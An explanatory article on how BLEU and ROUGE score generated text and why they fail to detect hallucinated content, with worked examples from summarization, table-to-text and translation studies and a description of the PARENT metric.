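# Why Reference-Based Overlap Metrics Fail to Detect Hallucination in Generated Text, and the Alternatives

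## Overlap metrics and hallucination: the terms explained

An overlap metric scores machine-written text by counting the words and word sequences that the text shares with another text, usually one that a person wrote for the same task. The two best known are BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation), which Lin introduced in 2004 for summarization. Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), the field that builds systems to produce text, have used both for about two decades to compare those systems.

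Hallucination is content in a generated text that is false or that the source material does not support, such as an invented date in a summary. Overlap metrics detect such content poorly, partly because of how they count words and partly because of the human-written references they compare the text with.

### Candidate, reference and source

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a news article about vaccines as an example. According to the article, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Suppose a system has to summarize this article in one sentence.

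The article is the source, or grounding text: the document, table or other evidence that the summary should rest on. Before the test, an editor writes a good summary to serve as a model. That is the reference:

> The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2019.

The sentence that the system produces is the candidate:

> The first Ebola vaccine won FDA approval in 2019.

A BLEU or ROUGE program takes the candidate and the reference as its input. The source plays no part in the calculation.

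### How ROUGE and BLEU count

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The candidate above has nine 1-grams (single words) and eight 2-grams ("the first", "first Ebola" and so on). N-gram precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference. N-gram recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate.

ROUGE-N applies these two ideas directly. Write cand(g) for the number of times an n-gram g occurs in the candidate and ref(g) for the number of times it occurs in the reference, and sum over all n-grams of length N:

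ROUGE-N recall = Σ min(cand(g), ref(g)) ÷ Σ ref(g)

ROUGE-N precision = Σ min(cand(g), ref(g)) ÷ Σ cand(g)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, seven words match: "the", "first", "Ebola", "vaccine", "FDA", "in" and "2019". The reference has ten words and the candidate nine, so ROUGE-1 recall is 7/10, precision is 7/9 and F1 is 0.74. "Approval" and "approved" count as different words unless the program strips word endings first. Only two 2-grams match, "the first" and "in 2019", so ROUGE-2 recall is 2/9, precision is 2/8 and F1 is 0.24.

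ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the candidate, then:

ROUGE-L recall = LCS ÷ r

ROUGE-L precision = LCS ÷ c

Here the longest common subsequence has five words, "the first vaccine in 2019". "FDA" is left out because it comes near the start of one sentence and near the end of the other. Recall is 5/10, precision is 5/9 and F1 is 0.53.

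A summary's recall and precision can differ widely. Ganesan (2018), in *ROUGE 2.0*, scored two summaries of phone reviews against one reference. A terse summary had a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.75. A chatty one, with an aside about a present for a girlfriend, had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.20. Their F1 scores were 0.57 and 0.31, although both covered the main points of the reference.

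BLEU uses precision alone, for n-grams of length one to four, and combines the four values:

pₙ = Σ min(cand(g), ref(g)) ÷ Σ cand(g), for n-grams of length n

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The minimum in the first line is BLEU's "clipping", which caps each n-gram's matches at its count in the reference. A candidate that repeats "the" nine times would otherwise have a perfect 1-gram precision, but it scores 2/9 because the reference contains "the" only twice. If an item has several references, the cap is the highest count in any one of them. The fourth root makes the combination a geometric mean, so one very low precision pulls the whole score down. BP is the brevity penalty. BLEU has no recall term, so without some penalty a system could reach a high precision by producing only two or three safe words.

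For the Ebola sentences, c is 9 and r is 10, so the penalty is exp(−1/9), or 0.89. Using only 1-grams and 2-grams, the score would be 0.89 × √(7/9 × 2/8), about 0.39. Standard BLEU also uses 3-grams, and the two sentences share none, so one factor is zero and a true, well-formed sentence gets a BLEU score of zero. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets rather than single sentences, and they added up the matches across the set before dividing. Programs that score single sentences usually add a small constant to avoid the zeros.

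ROUGE and BLEU scores can each be computed in different ways. Researchers usually report the F1 versions of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) trace that habit to a 2015 paper whose choice of settings had no empirical motivation. Software packages also differ in how they split text into words, so BLEU scores from different packages may not be comparable. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) found no implementation details in about 63% of the papers that used either metric.

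### What the metrics were for, and how far they spread

Much of the appeal of overlap metrics is their low cost. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) gives the usual reasons for automatic evaluation: it is cheaper and faster than human evaluation, and developers need it to tune their systems. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in one protocol for checking the accuracy of generated text, an annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes for a 300-word text, at about $30 a text. A computer can calculate ROUGE for thousands of texts at almost no cost.

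According to Ganesan, the organizers of the shared summarization evaluations of the 2000s ranked competing systems by their improvement over a baseline on the same task. For ranking, it hardly matters what a ROUGE score of 0.30 means, as long as better systems tend to score higher. Gehrmann and colleagues also distinguish between selecting the best model and characterizing how good it is, and they describe current evaluation practice as selecting the best model.

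This was a reasonable trade-off for the systems of the time. Early summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, so they seldom invented facts and differed mainly in which sentences they picked. Translation systems produced clumsy grammar and wrong words. N-gram counts can measure faults like these at least roughly, especially when averaged over many texts. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* compared 21 automatic metrics with human ratings and found that they reflected the ratings of individual outputs only weakly, yet performed reliably at the level of whole systems. Averaging reduces the effect of chance wording in single sentences, but it does not help detect a fault that barely changes the score.

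Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that large language models (LLMs) nearly always produce fluent text, so evaluators now care more about accuracy, hallucinations and omissions than about readability. Reiter adds that it makes little sense to grade a text by how closely it resembles a human-written reference if the text may well be better than the reference.

Using BLEU and ROUGE became a habit among researchers. Reiter found that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 International NLG Conference contained a structured quantitative test. By 2010, reviewers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarization paper. Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. Schmidtová and colleagues manually reviewed 110 papers from 2023 and recorded 634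 uses of automatic metrics, most often BLEU (95) and ROUGE (92). The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in 76.9% of these uses.

The most recent large count shows that researchers have partly moved away from overlap metrics. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,334 NLG papers from 2020 to 2025 in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, using language models to extract the data and people to check samples of it. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. Among translation papers, the share using BLEU fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, while COMET, a metric that learns from human ratings, reached 39.0%. In summarization, ROUGE still led, together with BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning. The share of papers that used an LLM to grade outputs rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

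Yang and colleagues also checked whether authors name the quality a metric should measure. In a sample of 50 papers, authors did so for 12% of BLEU mentions and 11% of ROUGE mentions, and the stated qualities ranged from coherence to grammar. So most papers don't explicitly claim that ROUGE measures truth. They report it as a sign of general quality, which a reader can easily assume includes accuracy. However, in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) found that n-gram metrics are still popular for judging whether LLM output is faithful, despite their well-known faults.

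### Kinds of error, and what counts as hallucination

A candidate can differ from its reference in several ways, only some of which are hallucinations. The table below uses the Ebola article and the editor's one-sentence reference.

| Departure | Example of a candidate | Compared with the source | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2021. | Conflicts with it | Conflicts with it |
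| Fabrication | The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2019 after a trial in Norway. | No mention of a trial in Norway | No mention of a trial in Norway |
| Omission | The FDA approved a vaccine in 2019. | Leaves out Ebola | Leaves out Ebola |
| True addition | The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2019, five years after the outbreak. | Fully supported | No mention of the outbreak |

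The contradiction and the fabrication are hallucinations. An omission may spoil a summary, but it adds nothing false, and the true addition is not an error. However, someone with only the reference could not tell the true addition from the fabrication, because the reference contains neither.

Researchers mostly classify hallucinations by their relation to the source. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as the year 2021 does above, and extrinsic if a reader can neither confirm nor refute it from the source. Their example of the extrinsic kind is a summary of the same article that says China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention. Extrinsic hallucinations therefore include true statements that a model has drawn from its training data, as well as inventions. Ji and colleagues note that these true statements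 can make a text more informative, but most authors still treat them with caution because readers cannot check them against the source.

This relies on a distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness. A text is faithful if a given text, normally the source, supports everything in it. It is factually correct if what it states is true. Suppose the article had misprinted the year of approval as 2018. A summary that repeated 2018 would be faithful but false, while one that gave the correct year would be true but unfaithful. Ji and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work on summarization by Maynez and colleagues. They also cite researchers who treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes faithfulness and factual correctness the same.

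What counts as a hallucination also depends on the task. Summarization researchers tolerate very little unsupported content, while those who study open-ended dialogue tolerate more because a chatbot should also be engaging. In question answering, researchers often check output against world knowledge instead of a source document, so they usually test whether it is true. Most of the translation papers that Ji and colleagues reviewed use the word only for output completely disconnected from the original sentence. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore measure quite different things.

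### Statistics for testing a metric

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human labels or by running it on texts with known errors. This is called meta-evaluation. According to Malin and colleagues, a common check is the Pearson or Spearman correlation between the metric's scores and human judgments. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation compares only their order. It is 1 if the metric and the human raters rank the texts identically, 0 if the rankings have no consistent relation, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

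When human labels are yes or no, many studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated text as more suspect than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An overlap score can serve as a detector if we treat low overlap as a sign of hallucination. The AUROC then measures how well the score separates hallucinated texts from sound ones, without requiring a cutoff.

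Cohen's kappa measures how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, corrected for chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, and it can be much lower than the raw percentage. In the study by Yang and colleagues, two annotators judged which quality each metric was supposed to measure. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.49, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement.

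## How word matching scores a false statement

When a candidate differs from its reference, ROUGE and BLEU lower the score by an amount that does not depend on whether the difference is an error. This is because their formulas use only the n-gram counts cand(g) and ref(g), the text lengths c and r and, for ROUGE-L, the length of the longest common subsequence, none of which depends on what the words mean.

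### One unmatched word is as good as another

Suppose we replace a candidate word that the reference lacks with a different word that the reference also lacks. Any n-gram g that covers this position has ref(g) = 0 both before and after the change, so it never matches. The candidate's other n-grams don't change, so Σ min(cand(g), ref(g)) stays the same for every n. The length c also stays the same, and so do the number of n-grams in the candidate and the brevity penalty. The longest common subsequence cannot include either word, so its length doesn't change. The BLEU score and every ROUGE score therefore stay the same, whether the new word is a synonym, a vague term or a falsehood.

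*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares the reference "The weather is cold today" with the candidate "It is freezing today". Only "is" and "today" match, which gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 2/5, or 0.40, and a ROUGE-L F1 of about 0.44. The example is meant to show that ROUGE may undervalue a sentence that expresses the same meaning in different words. But "It is boiling today" gets the same scores, even though it contradicts the reference.

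Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) made an early version of this argument in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They used a machine translation of a news sentence about a man on his way to a plane for Miami. It contained the words "when" and "taken", which appeared in none of the four human reference translations. They pointed out that replacing those words with "black" and "helicopters" would leave the BLEU score unchanged.

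Some programs loosen the definition of a match by stripping word endings or, like the metric METEOR, accepting listed synonyms. Fewer true words then count as mismatches, but the argument still applies to any word left unmatched.

### The Cotto example

In a 2018 blog post, Reiter connected this weakness with hallucination, using outputs from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for systems that turn short lists of facts about restaurants into sentences. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) compared 62 such systems from 17 institutions.

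One input list gave a name (Cotto), a type (coffee shop) and a location (near The Bakers). The TGEN system fabricated a low price range. GONG omitted the type, producing "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", and SHEFF2 contradicted it with "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers". Reiter objected that BLEU and similar metrics count each of these errors only as a mismatch, just as they would a paraphrase, even though a paraphrase is at worst a minor problem and a false statement is unacceptable.

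Reiter then supposed that the reference was "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers". The table shows how several candidates score against it. The ROUGE scores leave out punctuation, while BLEU counts each full stop as a word.

| Candidate | Compared with the facts | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotto is a pub near The Bakers. | Contradiction | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Cotto is a place near The Bakers. | True but vague | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
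| Cotto is a café near The Bakers. | True, with a synonym | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Cotto is near The Bakers. | Omission | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The Bakers is close to Cotto, which serves coffee. | True paraphrase | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers. | True, in two sentences | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Cotto is a cheap coffee shop near The Bakers. | Fabrication | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
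| Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers. | True addition | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The first three rows illustrate the argument above, since no cutoff on any of these scores could reject the pub sentence and accept the café sentence. The last two rows show the same problem with added words, where the invented "cheap" lowers each score by as much as the harmless "located".

The false "pub" sentence also scores higher than the plain omission. ROUGE-1 F1 simplifies to 2M ÷ (c + r), where M is the number of matching words and c and r are the word counts of the generated sentence and the reference. For the omission, this is 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 8), or 0.77. Adding "a pub" adds two words, one of which ("a") matches, so F1 rises to 2 × 6 ÷ (7 + 8), or 0.80. Extra words raise F1 whenever the share of them that are new matches is greater than half the current F1. A false phrase can easily meet that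 condition if it contains common words such as "a", "in" or "the". A system that leaves out a fact it is unsure of may therefore score lower than one that guesses wrong.

*Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) describes a competition system whose main fault was leaving facts out. Re-ranking its candidate sentences made the chosen ones more complete but lowered the BLEU score. The human references also left out facts, so part of this drop may come from the references rather than from the word matching.

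Reiter also guessed that the "pub" sentence would probably get a better BLEU score than the acceptable two-sentence version. With standard BLEU it scores lower, at 0.44 against 0.48. The "pub" sentence has precisions of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5 for n-grams of length one to four, and a brevity penalty of 0.88. The two-sentence version has precisions of 9/13, 7/12, 5/11 and 3/10, and no penalty. The order is the same with ROUGE-1 F1 (0.80 against 0.84). The guess would be right if BLEU only counted n-grams up to length three (0.60 against 0.57), two (0.70 against 0.64) or one (0.77 against 0.69). If we drop the full stops, the "pub" sentence has no matching 4-gram, so its standard BLEU score is zero.

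The ranking therefore depends on the longest n-gram and the treatment of punctuation, neither of which relates to whether a sentence is true. The true version scores higher because it happens to keep the phrase "Cotto is a coffee shop" intact. The paraphrase in the fifth row is also true, but it comes last on every score. In Reiter's example, only the tie between the false, vague and synonymous sentences holds for every version of BLEU and ROUGE.

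Scores for whole systems average over many such cases. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports test-set BLEU scores of 0.66 for TGEN, 0.64 for GONG and 0.54 for SHEFF2. SHEFF2, which produced the "pub" sentence, does score lowest of the three. But the averages reflect fluency, word choice and omissions as well as false statements, so a developer cannot learn from them how often SHEFF2 contradicts its input, or that TGEN sometimes invents a price.

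### One wrong word in a long text

In an eight-word sentence a single mismatch at least lowers the score visibly. In a longer text the effect almost disappears. Take a reference of N words and a candidate that is identical except for one word in the interior, which we replace with a word that the reference lacks. Each text has N − n + 1 n-grams of length n, and exactly n of the candidate's n-grams cover the wrong word. The two texts are equally long, so precision, recall and F1 are all the same:

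ROUGE-n = 1 − n ÷ (N − n + 1)

A wrong word is "interior" if it has at least n − 1 words on each side. Fewer n-grams cover a wrong word closer to the edge, so the loss is even smaller. For BLEU, we take the geometric mean of this expression for n = 1 to 4.

| Length N | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 20 words | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 100 words | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
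| 300 words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A 100-word summary that matches the reference except for one false date or name scores 0.99 on ROUGE-1. An accurate summary of the same length that replaces ten of the reference's words with synonyms scores only 0.90. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes factual errors like the false date as "drowned out" by the overlap in the rest of the text.

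Overlap metrics also don't account for how much a wrong word changes the meaning. Suppose the reference is "Patients should take 5 mg of the drug at night". One candidate has "50 mg" instead of "5 mg", which is a tenfold overdose, and another has "this drug" instead of "the drug", which barely changes the meaning. Both differ from the reference in one interior word out of ten, so both get a ROUGE-1 of 0.90, a ROUGE-2 of 0.78 and a BLEU score of 0.66.

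### Negation, swapped names and additions

Adding one short word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wang and colleagues take the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and insert "not" after "am". With the original as reference, the negated version has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.93 and a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.77. "I am now writing my paper in Vancouver" gets the same scores, since "now" and "not" are both absent from the reference. In *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019) describe how adding a few negations to a reference summary produces a summary with the opposite meaning and a high score.

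The opposite problem arises when a correct paraphrase contains a negation. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two machine translations of a news sentence in which Iran announces that its minister Kharazi will boycott a conference. The first garbles the sentence and drops the boycott, but shares 27 words, 20 2-grams, 15 3-grams and 10 4-grams with the references. The second translates the boycott as "will not attend" and shares 24 words, 19 2-grams, 15 3-grams and 12 4-grams. The counts are close, but the human ratings differ. Two judges rated how much of the meaning each translation kept on a scale from 1 to 5, and they gave the first a 3 and a 2 and the second a 5 and a 4.

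Swapping two names adds no words that are missing from the reference. "The Bakers is a coffee shop near Cotto" contains the same eight words as Reiter's reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.00, although the list of facts does not support calling The Bakers a coffee shop. Longer n-grams reflect the change, but not strongly. ROUGE-2 is 0.71, the same after rounding as for the true two-sentence version, and BLEU is 0.55, against 0.48 for the true version. This unsupported sentence therefore does what Reiter expected the "pub" sentence to do. ROUGE-L, which depends on word order across the whole sentence, ranks the two correctly, with 0.63 for the false sentence and 0.84 for the true version. But its advantage shrinks as texts get longer. If two single-word names on either side of a verb are swapped in the middle of a 100-word text, ROUGE-L is still 0.98 and ROUGE-2 is 0.96.

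BLEU allows far more reordering than this. It accounts for word order only through matching n-grams of two or more words, so we can cut a candidate wherever two neighboring words form no matching 2-gram and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. For a candidate with k words and b matching 2-grams, Callison-Burch and colleagues put the number of possible orders at (k − b)!. The translation about the Miami plane has 18 words and 10 matching 2-grams, so it has 8!, or 40,320, orders with at least as many matches. The number exceeded 10 to the power of 73 for some translations in the same evaluation. Most of these versions are gibberish, but some are fluent sentences that attribute the action to the wrong person.

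Adding text to a candidate can't lower its ROUGE recall, which divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference. TGEN's text described Cotto as "a coffee shop with a low price range" and gave the location in a second sentence. Its 16 words include all eight words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1.00 despite the invented price range. GONG's vague sentence contains no invented details but has a recall of 0.75. TGEN's ROUGE-1 F1 score is lower, at 0.67, but a true text of the same length with the same matches would also score 0.67.

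BLEU is based on precision, so it should discourage additions, but its brevity penalty counteracts this for short candidates. "Cotto is near The Bakers" scores 0.37 after the penalty multiplies its score by 0.61. Adding an invented detail, as in "Cotto is expensive and near The Bakers", lowers all four n-gram precisions but raises the multiplier to 0.88, so BLEU falls by less than 0.01, to 0.36.

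### More references

BLEU can use several references per item, which helps with synonyms. If a second reference calls Cotto a café, the candidate with "café" gains a match and scores higher than the one with "pub". But the references would have to contain every acceptable wording to separate true words from false ones in general, because BLEU treats all words missing from the references the same.

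Extra references also give false statements more words to match. Suppose the candidate is "The FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola in 2014" and the reference is the same sentence with the correct year, 2019. Nine of the ten words match. If we add a second correct reference, such as "Five years after the 2014 outbreak, the first Ebola vaccine won approval," the candidate's 1-gram precision rises from 0.90 to 1.00, because BLEU accepts a match with either reference and the second contains "2014". Callison-Burch and colleagues warn that a candidate can combine items from different translations, and that the risk grows with each reference.

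Tests with human ratings give little reason to expect that adding references will, by itself, improve a metric much. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, scored six commercial Chinese-to-English systems with up to eight references and found no significant gain in correlation with human judgments beyond the first. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) reports that, across 22 translation systems, several references together did no better than one, while a single set of newly written or paraphrased references did improve the correlation. *deltaBLEU* (2015) reports that adding references that raters had scored poorly made BLEU agree less well with human ratings, because BLEU counts a poor reference as fully as a good one. All three studies concern overall quality, so they bear on hallucination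 only indirectly.

The best evidence for BLEU comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used 889 prompts from a public site where users compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Strong language models wrote reference answers, and the chatbot answer with the higher BLEU score against them counted as BLEU's choice. With five references, this choice matched the users' choice 74.2% of the time, within four percentage points of two reward models, which are large models trained on human preferences to judge answers. Always choosing the longer answer matched 65.1% of the time. A single reference from a strong model gave more than 72% agreement, while one from a very small model gave only 60.9%.

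Chang and colleagues attribute part of this success to factuality. In their example, a user asks in two languages for the world population in 2000. An answer that gives the reference's figure of 6.1 billion gets a BLEU score of 0.18, and a rambling one with several wrong figures gets 0.10. Overlap can therefore favor a true answer when a good reference states the same fact in the same form. But BLEU matches only the characters "6.1", so "6,100 million" would miss just as 6.955 billion does. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU performed poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look different. Users' preferences are a loose test of truth too, since they also reflect layout, completeness and tone. The result makes BLEU a respectable guide to which of two answers is better overall, but BLEU still has no way to find the false sentence in either of them.

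### Weighting rare words

Equal weights are the easiest part of the problem to fix. Doddington proposed a variant of BLEU, called the NIST score, in which a matching n-gram counts for more if it is rare in the references. Missing a dosage then lowers the score more than missing "the". But any unmatched n-gram adds nothing to the score, so "pub", "place" and "café" still score the same.

Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, went further and applied weights to precision and recall separately. One of their weights is tf.idf, which is high for a word that occurs often in one document but in few others:

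tf.idf = (1 + log tf) × log(D ÷ df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, D the number of documents and df the number of documents that contain the word. They scored four French-to-English systems on 100 news texts and compared the results with human ratings of adequacy, meaning how much of the content a translation kept. BLEU's correlation with adequacy was 0.59. Recall with tf.idf weights reached 0.84 to 0.87, depending on the reference, and a second weighting scheme reached 0.91 to 0.92. With only four systems, none of these correlations was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The higher correlations still make sense, because weighted recall measures whether the important words of the reference appear in the translation.

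Recall cannot penalize invented content, so detecting hallucination depends on precision, which weighting words by importance can make less reliable. Babych and Hartley show this with two systems' translations of a French sentence about 38 company heads. Both translations matched the same number of words, so their unweighted scores were identical. Systran's kept the more important words and had higher weighted recall, 0.53 against 0.42. But its weighted precision was lower, 0.74 against 0.93, because its unmatched words, such as "undertaking" and "tread", were more unusual than the other system's "company" and "path". Babych and Hartley found that weighted precision tracked fluency rather than adequacy.

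For the Cotto sentences, suppose the six matching words weigh 6 in total, "pub" weighs 2 and the rarer "café" weighs 3. Weighted precision is then 6/8, or 0.75, for the false sentence and 6/9, or 0.67, for the true one, so weighting breaks the tie in favor of the false sentence. *CIDEr* (2014), a metric for image captions, can do the same. It represents the candidate and reference as vectors of tf.idf weights and computes the cosine of the angle between them. An unmatched word adds nothing to the dot product but increases the length of the candidate's vector, and a rarer word increases it more. An accurate but unusual word can therefore lower the score more than a common false one.

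## When the reference is incomplete or itself unsupported

Even a metric that recognized every paraphrase, matching "coffee shop" with "café" but not with "pub", would compare the candidate with the reference rather than with the source. The reference and the source rarely contain exactly the same information. The table shows how a single statement in the candidate would affect such a metric's score.

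| | The reference contains the statement | The reference lacks the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | Raises the score, rightly | Lowers precision, wrongly |
| The source does not support it | Raises the score, wrongly | Lowers precision, rightly |

The true addition to the Ebola summary, "five years after the outbreak", belongs in the top right cell. A statement falls in the bottom left cell only if the reference contains information that is not in the source, which happens more often than one might expect.

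### One good summary among many

*References Matter* (2025) measured how much people's summaries of the same document differ, using three datasets with about four to eleven human summaries per document. When each human summary was scored against the others as references, the average ROUGE-L was only 0.25 to 0.29. On the news dataset SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of the best and worst human summaries of an article typically differed by about 0.35.

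The choice of reference also affected how the systems ranked. The researchers drew one reference per document at random, ranked the summarization systems, and repeated this 100 times. On two of the datasets, most BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings were much more stable on the third dataset, whose summaries have at most 75 characters.

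Much of this variation comes from wording, since some metrics that allow for synonyms or compare meanings gave steadier rankings. But two good summaries can also select different facts, and most summarization datasets have only one reference per document. A system can therefore lose points for including a true fact that the reference omits.

### References that go beyond the source

The best-known evidence of unsupported content in references comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's opening sentence, and the rest of the article serves as the source. Journalists write such sentences to introduce a story, so they may include a person's first name or job title that the rest of the article never repeats.

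Three trained annotators read 500 of the articles, each with its reference and the summaries of four systems. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. Most of this content was extrinsic, appearing in 73.1% of references, while 7.4% of references misrepresented something in the article. Maynez and colleagues presumed the references were true and did not check them against outside evidence. The 76.9% therefore measures how often the BBC references were unfaithful to their articles, not how often they were factually wrong.

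The four systems were trained on XSum references, and their summaries contained unsupported content about as often as the references did, in 73.1% to 79.3% of cases. But most of what the systems added was false. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the source, and only another 7.8% were true despite containing unsupported content.

ROUGE can give a summary a higher score for guessing a detail that a journalist put in the reference but that isn't in the article. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but doesn't give the year of the election, which the reference does. A fine-tuned GPT model produced a summary about "Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election, with the wrong surname and the wrong party. Its ROUGE-1 F1 was 0.42. The published scores imply that 7 of its 17 words matched a 16-word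 reference, so deleting the unsupported "2016" would have lowered F1 to 2 × 6 ÷ (16 + 16), or 0.38.

Adding a guessed word to a summary with a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.40 raises the score on average if the word has more than a 20% chance of matching the reference, by the same rule that favored the "pub" sentence over the omission. A system could therefore improve its average score by adding years and first names that are wrong almost four times in five.

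In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labeled 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 XSum summaries written by BART, a pretrained language model. About 15.5% were true but unsupported by the article, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. In one case the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly expanded this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

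To trace this knowledge, Cao and colleagues trained one model to fill in missing entities in XSum summaries and another to do the same in a different news dataset. Many of the true but unsupported entities had a high probability under the XSum model but a low probability under the other, so BART had probably learned many of them from XSum's training references. Cao and colleagues consider such additions useful background, and Maynez and colleagues also accept them if they are true. But the same tendency to add unsupported details produced the false additions, which were nearly as common.

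### PARENT: using the table as well as the reference

The same problem occurs in table-to-text generation, where a system describes the contents of a table. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examines WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with descriptions from Wikipedia. Crowd workers judged that 62% of the references contained information a reader could not infer from the table. Agreement among the workers was only fair (a kappa of 0.30), partly because they differed on what counts as a reasonable inference.

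Dhingra and colleagues proposed a metric called PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table). It gives credit to an n-gram if either the reference or the table supports it. In the simpler of its two versions, the table's support for an n-gram g is w(g), the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table. Write m(g) for min(cand(g), ref(g)), the number of matches with the reference. Then, for n-grams of length n:

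Precision = Σ [m(g) + (cand(g) − m(g)) × w(g)] ÷ Σ cand(g)

Reference recall = Σ m(g) × w(g) ÷ Σ ref(g) × w(g)

An n-gram that matches the reference gets full credit in the precision, and any other gets w(g). In the recall, the same weights remove reference content that the table lacks, so a system doesn't lose points for leaving it out. PARENT takes geometric means of both quantities over lengths one to four. It then adds a second kind of recall, which measures how much of the table the candidate covers:

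Table recall = average over the table's entries of LCS(entry, candidate) ÷ words in the entry

Recall = (reference recall)^(1−λ) × (table recall)^λ

The parameter λ sets how much the table counts relative to the reference. The PARENT score is the F1 of this precision and recall.

In a shortened version of an example from Dhingra and colleagues, the table lists a name (Michael Dahlquist), a birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and an occupation (drummer). The reference is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the band Silkworm", although the table does not mention a band. The scores below use only 1-grams and set λ to 0.5. Reference recall is 1 for all three candidates, because each contains "Michael", "Dahlquist" and "drummer", the only words in the reference that the table supports.

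| Candidate | Ordinary precision | PARENT precision | Table recall | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle. | 5/7 | 6/7 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Boston. | 5/7 | 5/7 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in Silkworm. | 7/7 | 7/7 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

PARENT can distinguish Seattle from Boston, but ordinary precision cannot, since the reference mentions neither. In the third row, the table does not support "Silkworm", yet that candidate scores highest because PARENT gives full credit for any match with the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accepted this limit because they thought a system was very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" unless it was in the table. The XSum results make that assumption doubtful, and a modern language model may well have been trained on the Wikipedia article.

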